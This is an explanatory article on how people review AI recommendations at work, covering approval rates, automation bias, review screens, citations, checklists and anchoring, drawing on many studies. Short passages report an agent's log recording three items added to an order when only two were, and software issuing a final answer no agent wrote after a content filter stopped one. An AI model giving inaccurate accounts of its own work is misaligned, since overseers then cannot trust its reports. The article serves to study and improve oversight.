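# Human review of AI recommendations at work: interfaces, review time and approval rates

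## The review step and its four possible outcomes

Many organisations use AI systems to recommend decisions, such as paying an invoice, sending a reply or refusing a claim. In the review step, an employee accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation before anything happens. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that this step is appealing because it is the last moment at which a person can intervene before the output takes effect.

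*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a working system that reads supplier invoices. Software identifies the supplier and converts the pages to structured text, and a language model extracts fields such as amounts, dates and tax numbers, with a confidence score for each. Fixed rules check, for instance, that the subtotal plus tax equals the total. An invoice that fails a rule, or scores below a threshold (typically between 80% and 90%), goes to a clerk. The clerk sees the document beside the extracted fields, with the doubtful ones highlighted, and corrects or confirms them. A flagged invoice takes about 45 seconds to process this way, compared with about 120 seconds by hand. For invoices that clear the thresholds, the screen offers a "rapid confirmation" option that doesn't require checking each field.

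*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined an invoice tracker in which the reviewer clicks to approve an invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it. After that, quite possibly nobody looks at the invoice again until a supplier complains.

A recommendation can be wrong without looking wrong. *TRACE* (2026) analyzes a case in which an AI agent handled a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The firm was an approved, low-risk vendor, and the amount matched the purchase order. But a new company policy required the procurement department to review any invoice above $25,000. The agent followed an outdated procedure and ignored a field in the vendor's record that called for this review. A clerk who saw only the approved vendor and the matching amounts would have had no reason to question the recommendation.

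### Counting the outcomes

Each recommendation is correct or wrong, and the reviewer either approves it unchanged or overrides it. An override is any decision to reject or change a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was wrong. The counts below are from an invented example of 1,000 invoices.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation correct** | 931 (correct and approved) | 19 (correct and overridden) | 950 |
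| **Recommendation wrong** | 20 (wrong and escaped) | 30 (wrong and caught) | 50 |
| **Total** | 951 | 49 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The error rate, *q*, is the share of recommendations that are wrong when they reach the reviewer: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes for the worse: 19 of 950, or 2%.
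- The approval rate, *A*, is the share of all recommendations that the reviewer accepts unchanged: 951 of 1,000, or 95.1%.

The approval rate can be calculated from the other three, but an organisation usually has only the bottom row of the table. Its software logs 951 approvals and 49 overrides, and it records an escaped error the same way as a correct approval. To split those totals into right and wrong decisions, someone has to know the correct answers, perhaps because they planted errors in the queue.

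The 2 per cent false alarm rate also matters, because correct invoices are so common that 19 of the 49 overrides in the table were of invoices that were fine. Often such an override only delays a payment, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which scores AI-built tools for screening invoices, treats the missed fault as the costly error in accounts payable. But a reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies.

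Accuracy figures from before and after review combine the errors reviewers fix with the correct documents they spoil. On 100 test documents, Gosmar and Zenezini measured 92.5% accuracy with automated checks alone and 98.5% once people made corrections. If the reviewers spoiled nothing, the system as a whole removed 80% of the errors (6 points out of 7.5). If they spoiled 1% of the correct documents, it must have removed about 92% to reach the same accuracy. Some of the gain may not come from reviewers catching errors, because the system also used their corrections to rewrite the model's instructions.

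### Review as a detection task

The clerk has to pick out the few faulty invoices from the many good ones, using imperfect evidence. Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people who oversee AI.

Suppose every invoice gives the clerk some impression of wrongness. Wrong invoices give a stronger impression on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look normal. The clerk overrides when the impression passes a certain threshold, known in the theory as the criterion. She can miss errors for two reasons. Her sensitivity may be low, meaning that right and wrong invoices look much alike to her. Or she may tell them apart quite well but have a high criterion, so that she wants very strong evidence before she objects and is too willing to approve.

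Both quantities follow from the catch rate and the false alarm rate. In the notation used here, the standard estimates that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out become

sensitivity = z(*d*) − z(*f*)

criterion = −½ [z(*d*) + z(*f*)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong invoices are equally spread out.

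Two hypothetical clerks, Ruth and Tom, each catch 20 of the 50 wrong invoices, or 40%. But Ruth overrides only 2 of the 950 correct invoices, while Tom overrides 190, so Ruth's sensitivity is about 2.6 and Tom's is about 0.6. If each moved their threshold until they overrode 2% of the correct invoices, on this model Ruth would catch 71% of the errors and Tom 7%. Ruth therefore mainly needs to object more readily. If Tom did the same, he would hold up still more good invoices for each error he found. He needs better evidence, or more knowledge of what a bad invoice looks like.

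Sensitivity and the threshold depend on different features of a job. Gaube and colleagues write that successful monitoring requires the relevant information to be available and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. Failure at any of these points lowers sensitivity. The threshold probably depends more on convenience and pressure. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives the hypothetical example of a member of staff who has dozens of student enquiries waiting and must choose whether to approve, edit or refer each one. If approving takes one click while rejecting takes several steps or a written justification, the workflow favours approval even when staff can see that something is wrong.

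### Three activities called review

People use the word "review" for activities that find different errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which two analysts have to produce a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. Both get an AI draft. One reads it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Either could also have ignored the draft, written the brief from scratch and compared the two, which would have taken at least ninety minutes.

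Redoing the work and comparing the results is the most thorough of these. Clinical researchers use a version called double data entry. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* defines it as two people entering the same form independently while a third resolves any discrepancies. This method finds a plausible wrong number as easily as an absurd one, because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing that a number looks wrong. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned people to different ways of checking typed data, and visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the data set. Those were typing errors, and an AI system's mistakes may be easier or harder to see. Redoing the work uses up the time the AI was meant to save, and it cannot find an error that both versions share. A clerk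 who followed the same outdated procedure as the agent would also have paid the $45,000.

To read the output for faults, a reviewer compares it with its sources, as the 34-minute analyst did. This finds contradictions between things the reviewer can see, but it is weak on omissions, because if the AI never consulted a policy, the output contains nothing to compare with it. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, people also found significantly more errors by reading aloud than by checking by eye.

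The quickest way to review an output is to accept it unless something looks odd, and this does catch some errors. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) classified about 7,000 AI checks on 200 applications. On average, 76% of the checks needed no manual validation because they were either correct or obviously wrong, such as a misplaced digit or a wrong capital letter. A glance is not enough for the remaining checks, roughly a quarter of the total. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes the worst of these errors, which don't feel wrong to the user and so don't prompt a check. The $45,000 invoice is an error of this type, and a reviewer relying on rapid confirmation would approve it.

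### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats contrary evidence as part of the concept. A pilot who follows a bad instruction therefore shows the bias if the flight instruments contradict it, but not if nothing does. By that test, a clerk who approves the $45,000 invoice with the procurement policy open on the screen shows automation bias. If the screen hides the policy, the payment is just as wrong, but the fault lies in the screen's design and not in automation bias.

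The bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the clerk pays because the system recommended payment. An error of omission is missing a problem the system failed to flag, as when a duplicate invoice goes through because no warning appeared.

The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, above all by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment. Eighty students completed simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and 100 events required their attention. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong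 instruction on six others.

Skitka gives the counts in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student followed none. They underestimated how many events the aid announced, guessing 81% on average when the true figure was 94%. Yet the aid prevented more errors than it caused, as students gave about 89 correct responses out of 100 with it and 84 without it.

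In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling participants to verify every directive, and showing the word "Verify" on the display made no measurable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce errors of omission.

Students handling several tasks on a 1990s simulator work under different conditions from accounts staff, but the effect is not limited to novices. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in one set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough reason to do so. The effect also seems to occur without divided attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a research review that found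 it in single tasks such as reading heart traces.

They also distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which people know of it and defer to the machine anyway. In rough signal detection terms, a clerk who never looks at the evidence has little sensitivity, and one who looks but defers has set the threshold for objecting too high.

### Two readings of a high approval rate

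Suppose a manager learns that the clerks approved 99% of the AI's recommendations last month. The AI may be good enough that the clerks rarely had cause to object, or the clerks may be approving its recommendations without checking them.

Some evidence supports the favourable reading. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that human involvement tends to lower accuracy in tasks where the AI outperforms people. In its example, a diagnostic tool is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%, which raises the question of how often the doctors will know when to overrule the tool. Reviewers in that position might do more harm by objecting more often.

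Some evidence points the other way. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes a study of accountants who use AI, in which junior staff were more likely than senior staff to take its output at face value, even when the software had marked it as uncertain. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. In a survey of 230 US bank professionals described in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, 34%, the largest share, named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements.

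A 100% approval rate can result from careful review or from no review at all. A clerk who carefully checks 1,000 correct recommendations and finds nothing to change has the same approval rate as a clerk who approves 1,000 recommendations without checking any, including ten that are wrong.

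## Screens that make a recommendation easier to verify

A clerk who means to check every invoice still depends on what the screen shows her. Suppose the $45,000 invoice arrives with the vendor's approved status, the matching purchase order and a paragraph on why payment is appropriate. To find the rule about procurement review, she would have to suspect it exists, look up the policy and read it, which could easily take ten minutes. If the screen displayed the rule beside the amount, the same check would take seconds. Reducing the time and effort needed to compare a claim with its evidence makes errors easier to find. Adding a persuasive paragraph may only make the clerk more confident.

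This idea, as applied to AI advice, comes from two papers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) distinguished how hard a task is to do from how hard an explanation of the answer is to check. Most earlier experiments had not found that explanations reduce overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong, but theirs found that they can.

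Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system answers that there is a route through a maze. Without further help, a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the system also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations that researchers had tested instead listed the features that weighed most in the model's prediction, such as the words that led it to classify a hotel review as fake. A person can understand from such a list how the model got its answer without knowing whether the answer is right.

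Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In the five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened when people saw just a recommendation and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when they already knew the results, and five cases is a small sample.

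A system can prove that a maze has a route by drawing it, but when the answer is that no route exists, there is nothing to draw. Approving an invoice involves a similar claim, that no policy prevents payment, and no single quotation can establish it.

### Explanations, source links and certainty scores

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates cues that make an answer cheaper to check from cues that make it look more authoritative. The distinction draws on an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with an AI answer to each. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Half the answers were wrong. Converted into the rates this reference uses, the results were:

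| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | Correct answers rejected (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Source links | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and source links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The catch rates are low because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Explanations made participants reject fewer answers, whether correct or wrong, so in signal detection terms they mostly raised the threshold for objecting. Source links helped participants reject more of the wrong answers and fewer of the correct ones, which improved their sensitivity. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the gain on wrong answers.

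Participants clicked a source in only 22% to 28% of cases, but that is enough to account for a ten-point gain, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when its sources contradicted it. However, links can also reassure people. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, participants' average confidence in their own answer was 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them. Kim and colleagues found that every source was real and relevant, so these links were better than many that reviewers will see.

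A written explanation can sometimes reveal that an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one case, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained such a contradiction.

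If people rarely follow links, a designer can put the evidence on the screen itself. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, where 208 online workers judged an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Participants could open each of the two documents behind a verdict with one click. Overall, 64% opened both documents for every claim. That share was 83% among those who saw no written explanation, but 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one, so an explanation partly took the place of the evidence.

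Explanations didn't clearly make participants more likely to follow the AI's wrong verdicts. Participants followed them 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with one that justified the verdict and 32% with one that described the AI's uncertainty, and these differences could be due to chance. Perhaps having the documents kept participants from being misled by the explanations, but the experiment didn't test this, because every participant had the documents.

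Warren and colleagues also showed a certainty score with each verdict. Participants used the verdict in 63% of cases when the score was above 50% and in 47% when it was below. By design, high-scoring verdicts were right no more often than low-scoring ones, so the score influenced people without helping them judge correctness. A score on a review screen is useful only if errors are more common when it is low. Even then, some reviewers may ignore it, like the junior accountants who accepted output that the software had marked as uncertain.

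In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied why explaining an AI's advice might make people's decisions worse. Two hundred people judged whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI system that the researchers had set to be right half the time. About half the participants saw which features of the car had driven each estimate. People who found the system more transparent also rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Overall, perceived transparency was associated with more of these mistakes, but with fewer when both attitudes were held constant. The researchers measured the attitudes with a questionnaire after a low-stakes task, so the causal explanation is tentative.

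A helpful-looking diagram can also lead people to trust wrong answers too much. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs (databases drawn as networks of facts) made this mistake.

### Citations in court review

Default judgments offer a test closer to office work. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, and someone at the court must check that the paperwork meets the law. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, whose attorneys spend about four minutes checking each file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen statutory requirements. Of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy debts,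 the researchers found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10% called for a smaller award and 32% needed amended paperwork.

Their AI assistant covers seven requirements, most of them split into narrower questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. For each question, the reviewer sees a recommendation ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"), a short reason, the quotation or table behind it, and a link to the original page with the passage highlighted. A language model first picks out quotations, and a separate step searches for each one in the filing and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation from the remaining quotations. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to wonder whether the model made up a quotation, though the quotation might still fail to support the conclusion.

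Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute training session and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Both groups had the same files and list of requirements. The comparison uses 204 case evaluations from each group.

Students' average accuracy per requirement was about 94% with the assistant and 88% without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent 12.8 seconds (26%) less on each requirement. Their confidence was about two points higher on a 100-point scale, which could be chance. The table covers the five requirements that some cases failed. Precision is the share of students' rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of defective filings that they rejected.

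| Requirement | Defective filings | Accuracy, without → with | Precision, without → with | Recall, without → with | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 78% → 88% | 41% → 57% | 91% → 97% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% → 92% | 34% → 57% | 68% → 63% | 31% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 90% → 91% | 46% → 49% | 61% → 94% | 24% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 86% → 95% | 30% → 57% | 79% → 86% | 30% |
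| Chain of ownership | 6 | 88% → 93% | 12% → 21% | 50% → 50% | 18% |

Accuracy improved mostly because students rejected fewer sound filings. Recall rose substantially on only one requirement, where students caught 17 of 18 defects instead of 11, and it changed by at most two cases on the others. Accuracy improved most clearly on payment date, balance and address. Checking these three requirements means searching many pages for a specific fact, which is where a citation saves the most work.

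Recall in this table is measured on defective filings, and the catch rate on wrong recommendations. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but in a few cases per requirement they followed a mistake where unaided students had got the answer right. The assistant alone averaged about 93% accuracy across the seven requirements, and students working with it averaged roughly one point higher. They did slightly worse than the assistant alone at judging whether the request matched the complaint.

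The experiment also had no group that saw the recommendations without the citations. It is good evidence that an assistant with citations is better than no assistant, at least for law students new to the work, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the citations and how much from having a fairly accurate second opinion.

### Faster checking without better accuracy

Reviewing an agent is harder than reviewing a document, because the reviewer has to judge a long series of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out a task. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent logs its plan, each action and its reasons, with summaries and screenshots.

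In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results with this log. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure. On another task, the log recorded three items added to a food order. The participant believed it, but the order contained only two.

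The second study tested three ways of summarising the log. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions behind it. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per task on average with the specification, against six and a half with the others. Each design had its own tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Participants who missed an error often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can easily give that impression, because a sensible plan looks the same in it whether or not the agent carried out each step properly.

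For the third study, the researchers built a fuller screen around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on a requirement or assumption led to the relevant part of the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New screen |
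|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when the participant missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. Based on the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either screen, so the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The speed gain is also uncertain because there were so few participants, and its confidence interval includes no effect.

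A screen can speed up error finding and raise confidence without raising the catch rate. Speed depends on how quickly a reviewer can reach the evidence for the listed items, while the catch rate depends on whether the error is among those items and whether the evidence exposes it. Suppose the aquarium screen lists the number of visitors, the number of visits and the price of a pass, all correctly ticked. The reviewer confirms each in a few seconds and becomes more confident each time. If the estimated youth price is missing from the list or wrongly ticked, these checks don't help her catch that error. Participants behaved in a similar way, often checking the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missing an error elsewhere.

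The ticks could be wrong because the researchers filled in the screen by hand from the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the screen marked it as met. In the court study, lawyers and court staff had drawn up the list from the statute, and every quotation could be traced to the original filing. That might explain some of the difference between the two results, though the comparisons also differed. The students without the assistant had no AI help, whereas participants in the agent study had the agent's answer and full log with either screen. Those participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which probably narrowed the difference in accuracy between the two screens.

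### What a draft leaves out

If a draft leaves out an allergy or an earlier payment, every sentence the reviewer checks may still be true, and nothing on the screen shows that something is missing.

Medicine has the best figures on this, because many clinicians now review notes that AI drafts from recordings of their consultations. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of such tools. They cite reported rates of invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions covering 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the inventions, 44% were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Omissions are more common, though, and O'Kane and colleagues note that they may be particularly hard to spot. In direct comparisons, AI left out less than clinicians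 did but invented more.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested AI-drafted discharge notes at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians each wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand and then, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with the drafts. An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and all of the physicians except the least experienced deleted it.

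The audit also found six drafts with omissions. The researchers compared these with the notes the physicians had written by hand, and in 21 of 36 cases (58%) the physician had left out the same item. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items weren't very important. They may be right, but it also suggests that many physicians would not have noticed the gap in a draft. The researchers counted how many physicians removed the invention but not how many restored the missing items, so the catch rate for omissions is unknown. Independent raters, who didn't know which notes were which, scored the edited notes slightly lower for completeness than the untouched drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5), so editing seems to have removed more than it added.

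Clinicians add back some of the information that AI-drafted notes leave out. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes from a Californian health system. Of 1,804 edits, 556 (31%) were insertions, 393 were deletions and the rest were replacements. Typical changes included adding a drug's dose or the location of a test. Some edits added specialist detail rather than correcting a mistake, and a record of edits can't show omissions that nobody noticed. These clinicians had also been in the room with the patient, so they could check the draft against their own memory, whereas a clerk seeing an invoice for the first time has no such memory to use.

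The screen can give the reviewer a list of required items, written in advance from the policy and not from the AI's draft. Each item then has either evidence beside it or a visible gap. For the $45,000 invoice, the line "Procurement review (required above $25,000): no record found" would show her the omission.

The court study offers indirect evidence that such lists help. Even the students without AI rejected 73% of the cases with defects that should have barred judgment, though there were only 11 such cases. The court had rejected none of the six in a sample of 92 requests. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the explicit checklist may have helped the students, who also had more than twice as long per case. A list can only cover the problems its writers thought of, and somebody has to update it when the policy changes.

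### What the AI should report about its own work

Some gaps depend on what happened while the AI was working, so a list written in advance can't cover them. A reviewer needs the AI system to report at least its assumptions, the inputs it couldn't get, which claims are uncertain and which steps failed.

Assumptions matter because an agent makes many small choices without instructions. In the aquarium task, Washington state residents and visitors paid different prices, and only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family were visitors. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues displayed such assumptions in their later studies, participants praised the feature and two used it to find errors. Participants also asked for a clear distinction between information that contradicted a requirement and information that the agent had failed to find, which the final screen included.

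Missing inputs and failed steps ought to be easier to report, because the logs of many failed runs already contain the information a reviewer needs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically started about a fifth of the way through, which left plenty of time for a warning. A language model annotated the logs, so the percentages depend on its accuracy.

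A separate text search found that a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the agent in charge in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In those runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone reviewing that answer would want to know this first.

It therefore seems sensible to take failed steps from the software's own records where possible, rather than rely on the model to mention them. If a program can't open a file, it can report that on the review screen whatever the model writes. Doubts and assumptions are harder to show because often only the model's output can reveal them. Disclosure also misses errors that the AI didn't notice. The agent that handled the $45,000 invoice had ignored the relevant field, so it might well have listed no doubts if asked.

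### One refund on two screens

In this invented example, a customer returns a $240 coffee machine that arrived with a cracked tank, and an AI system recommends a full refund. The shop has already paid her $60 towards a repair, and its policy is to deduct such payments from any refund, so the right amount is $180. The system tried to look up earlier payments, but the payment database didn't respond, and the system proceeded as if there had been none. Both screens below show the recommendation from the start, although a designer could hold it back until the reviewer has made her own judgment.

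| Element | Poor screen | Better screen | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A fluent paragraph about a loyal customer and a reasonable request | One short claim per line, each with its evidence | Experimental: Kim and colleagues found that explanations without sources increased acceptance of wrong answers |
| Evidence | None | The photo of the tank, the delivery record and the policy clause, on the same screen | Partly experimental: source links raised the catch rate in the same study, and most of the participants in Warren and colleagues' study opened evidence on the screen, but neither study compared the two arrangements |
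| Requirements | None | A fixed list from the refund policy, including "Deduct earlier payments" | Mixed: Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw promising results from a list of requirements in a small trial, then no higher catch rate in a controlled one |
| Failed step | Not mentioned | "Earlier payments: not checked, database did not respond", with a button to open the record | Sensible practice |
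| Assumption | "Refund: $240" | "Refund: $240, assuming no earlier payments" | Sensible practice: participants liked seeing assumptions, but nobody tested them separately |
| Certainty | "94% confident" | No score, unless the shop has found that low scores go with more errors | Experimental that scores sway people; the condition is sensible practice |
| Buttons | One click to approve, a written reason to reject | The same effort to approve, change or reject | Sensible practice |

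On the poor screen, everything the reviewer can see supports the refund. She could find the $60 payment only by deciding on her own to search the payment records, and the paragraph and the score both discourage that. On the better screen, one of several lines has no evidence beside it, and checking it takes a click and a few seconds. The layout can't make her check, but if she opens the record, she will find the payment and can change the refund to $180. How many more errors a shop would catch this way also depends on how its reviewers use the time they save.

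## Whether reviewers judge before or after seeing the AI's answer

Both refund screens showed the AI's figure from the start. A reviewer who reads "Refund: $240" before she opens the file starts with that number in mind, which can change what she looks for.

Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information and adjust too little away from it. In the coffee machine case, the reviewer might see $240 and look for reasons it could be right. She finds that the receipt shows that price, the photo shows a cracked tank and the customer returned the machine in time, so she stops looking and approves. Those facts show that the shop owes the customer a refund, but they fit a refund of $180 just as well because they have no bearing on the $60 it has already paid.

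Suppose the reviewer must enter an amount before the screen shows the AI's figure. She can't look for support for a number she hasn't seen, so she works through the refund policy, including the clause on earlier payments, and arrives at $180. When the screen shows $240, she knows to check the $60 difference. But if she forgets the clause, she also arrives at $240, and the match wrongly reassures her.

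In public administration, the AI's answer usually comes first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe the standard sequence, in which the software gives its assessment and an official then confirms or modifies it without recording a separate judgment.

### Wrong grades with a human or an AI label

People may also defer more or less to a first answer depending on who they think produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher read a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The 5 was too low in the harsh condition, where four answers were right and the work deserved 8, and too high in the lenient condition,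 where one was right and it deserved 2. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that a colleague or an AI system had given the 5.

They then measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Average distance from the fair mark | "Colleague" label | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (gave 5, deserved 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
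| Lenient (gave 5, deserved 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

In the harsh condition, the gap was 0.30 points (22%) larger under the AI label in a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, and 0.20 points (14%) larger in the raw averages. In the lenient condition, the difference between the labels could easily be chance. When correcting lenient marks, teachers were further off than in the harsh condition, whichever label they saw.

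Goulas and colleagues infer that deference depends on the direction of the error and on how credible the source seems. From their statistical analysis, they attribute much of the harsh-grading effect to teachers seeing the AI as able and, to a lesser extent, responsible. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people read strictness as competence. This explanation is less secure than the main result. The teachers gave their opinions of the grader after they had marked the work, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both conditions, which is hard to square with an explanation based on the AI's perceived competence.

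The effect seemed to come mainly from teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of the differences between groups are uncertain. Every teacher saw a mark first, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from ordinary disagreement about marking. If the result carries over to offices, reviewers might be less likely to catch a wrongly refused claim when an AI system refused it than when a colleague did.

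### Warning reviewers about AI errors

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tried this in three experiments from a research programme at the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI system suggested a label for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always on the same kind of sample. Because there were only two labels, anyone who misclassified one of those ten gave the same answer as the AI.

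| Experiment | Warning at the start | Wrong labels accepted, warned | Wrong labels accepted, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 (243 people online) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

Another group in the first experiment learned that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information. They accepted 20% of the wrong labels, which wasn't clearly different from the rate in either of the other groups.

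The third experiment repeated the second and added a group who worked without the AI. This group misclassified only 4% of the same samples, far fewer than either assisted group. In this experiment, the warning's benefit while the AI was running almost disappeared.

Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and asked everyone to continue alone. The error rate on the kind of sample the AI had got wrong was 15% for people who had received the warning, 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning, and 6% for those who had never had its help. The warned group no longer differed clearly from the unaided one. The researchers take this as a sign that the warning kept people from learning the AI's mistake. They may be right, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ clearly from each other either.

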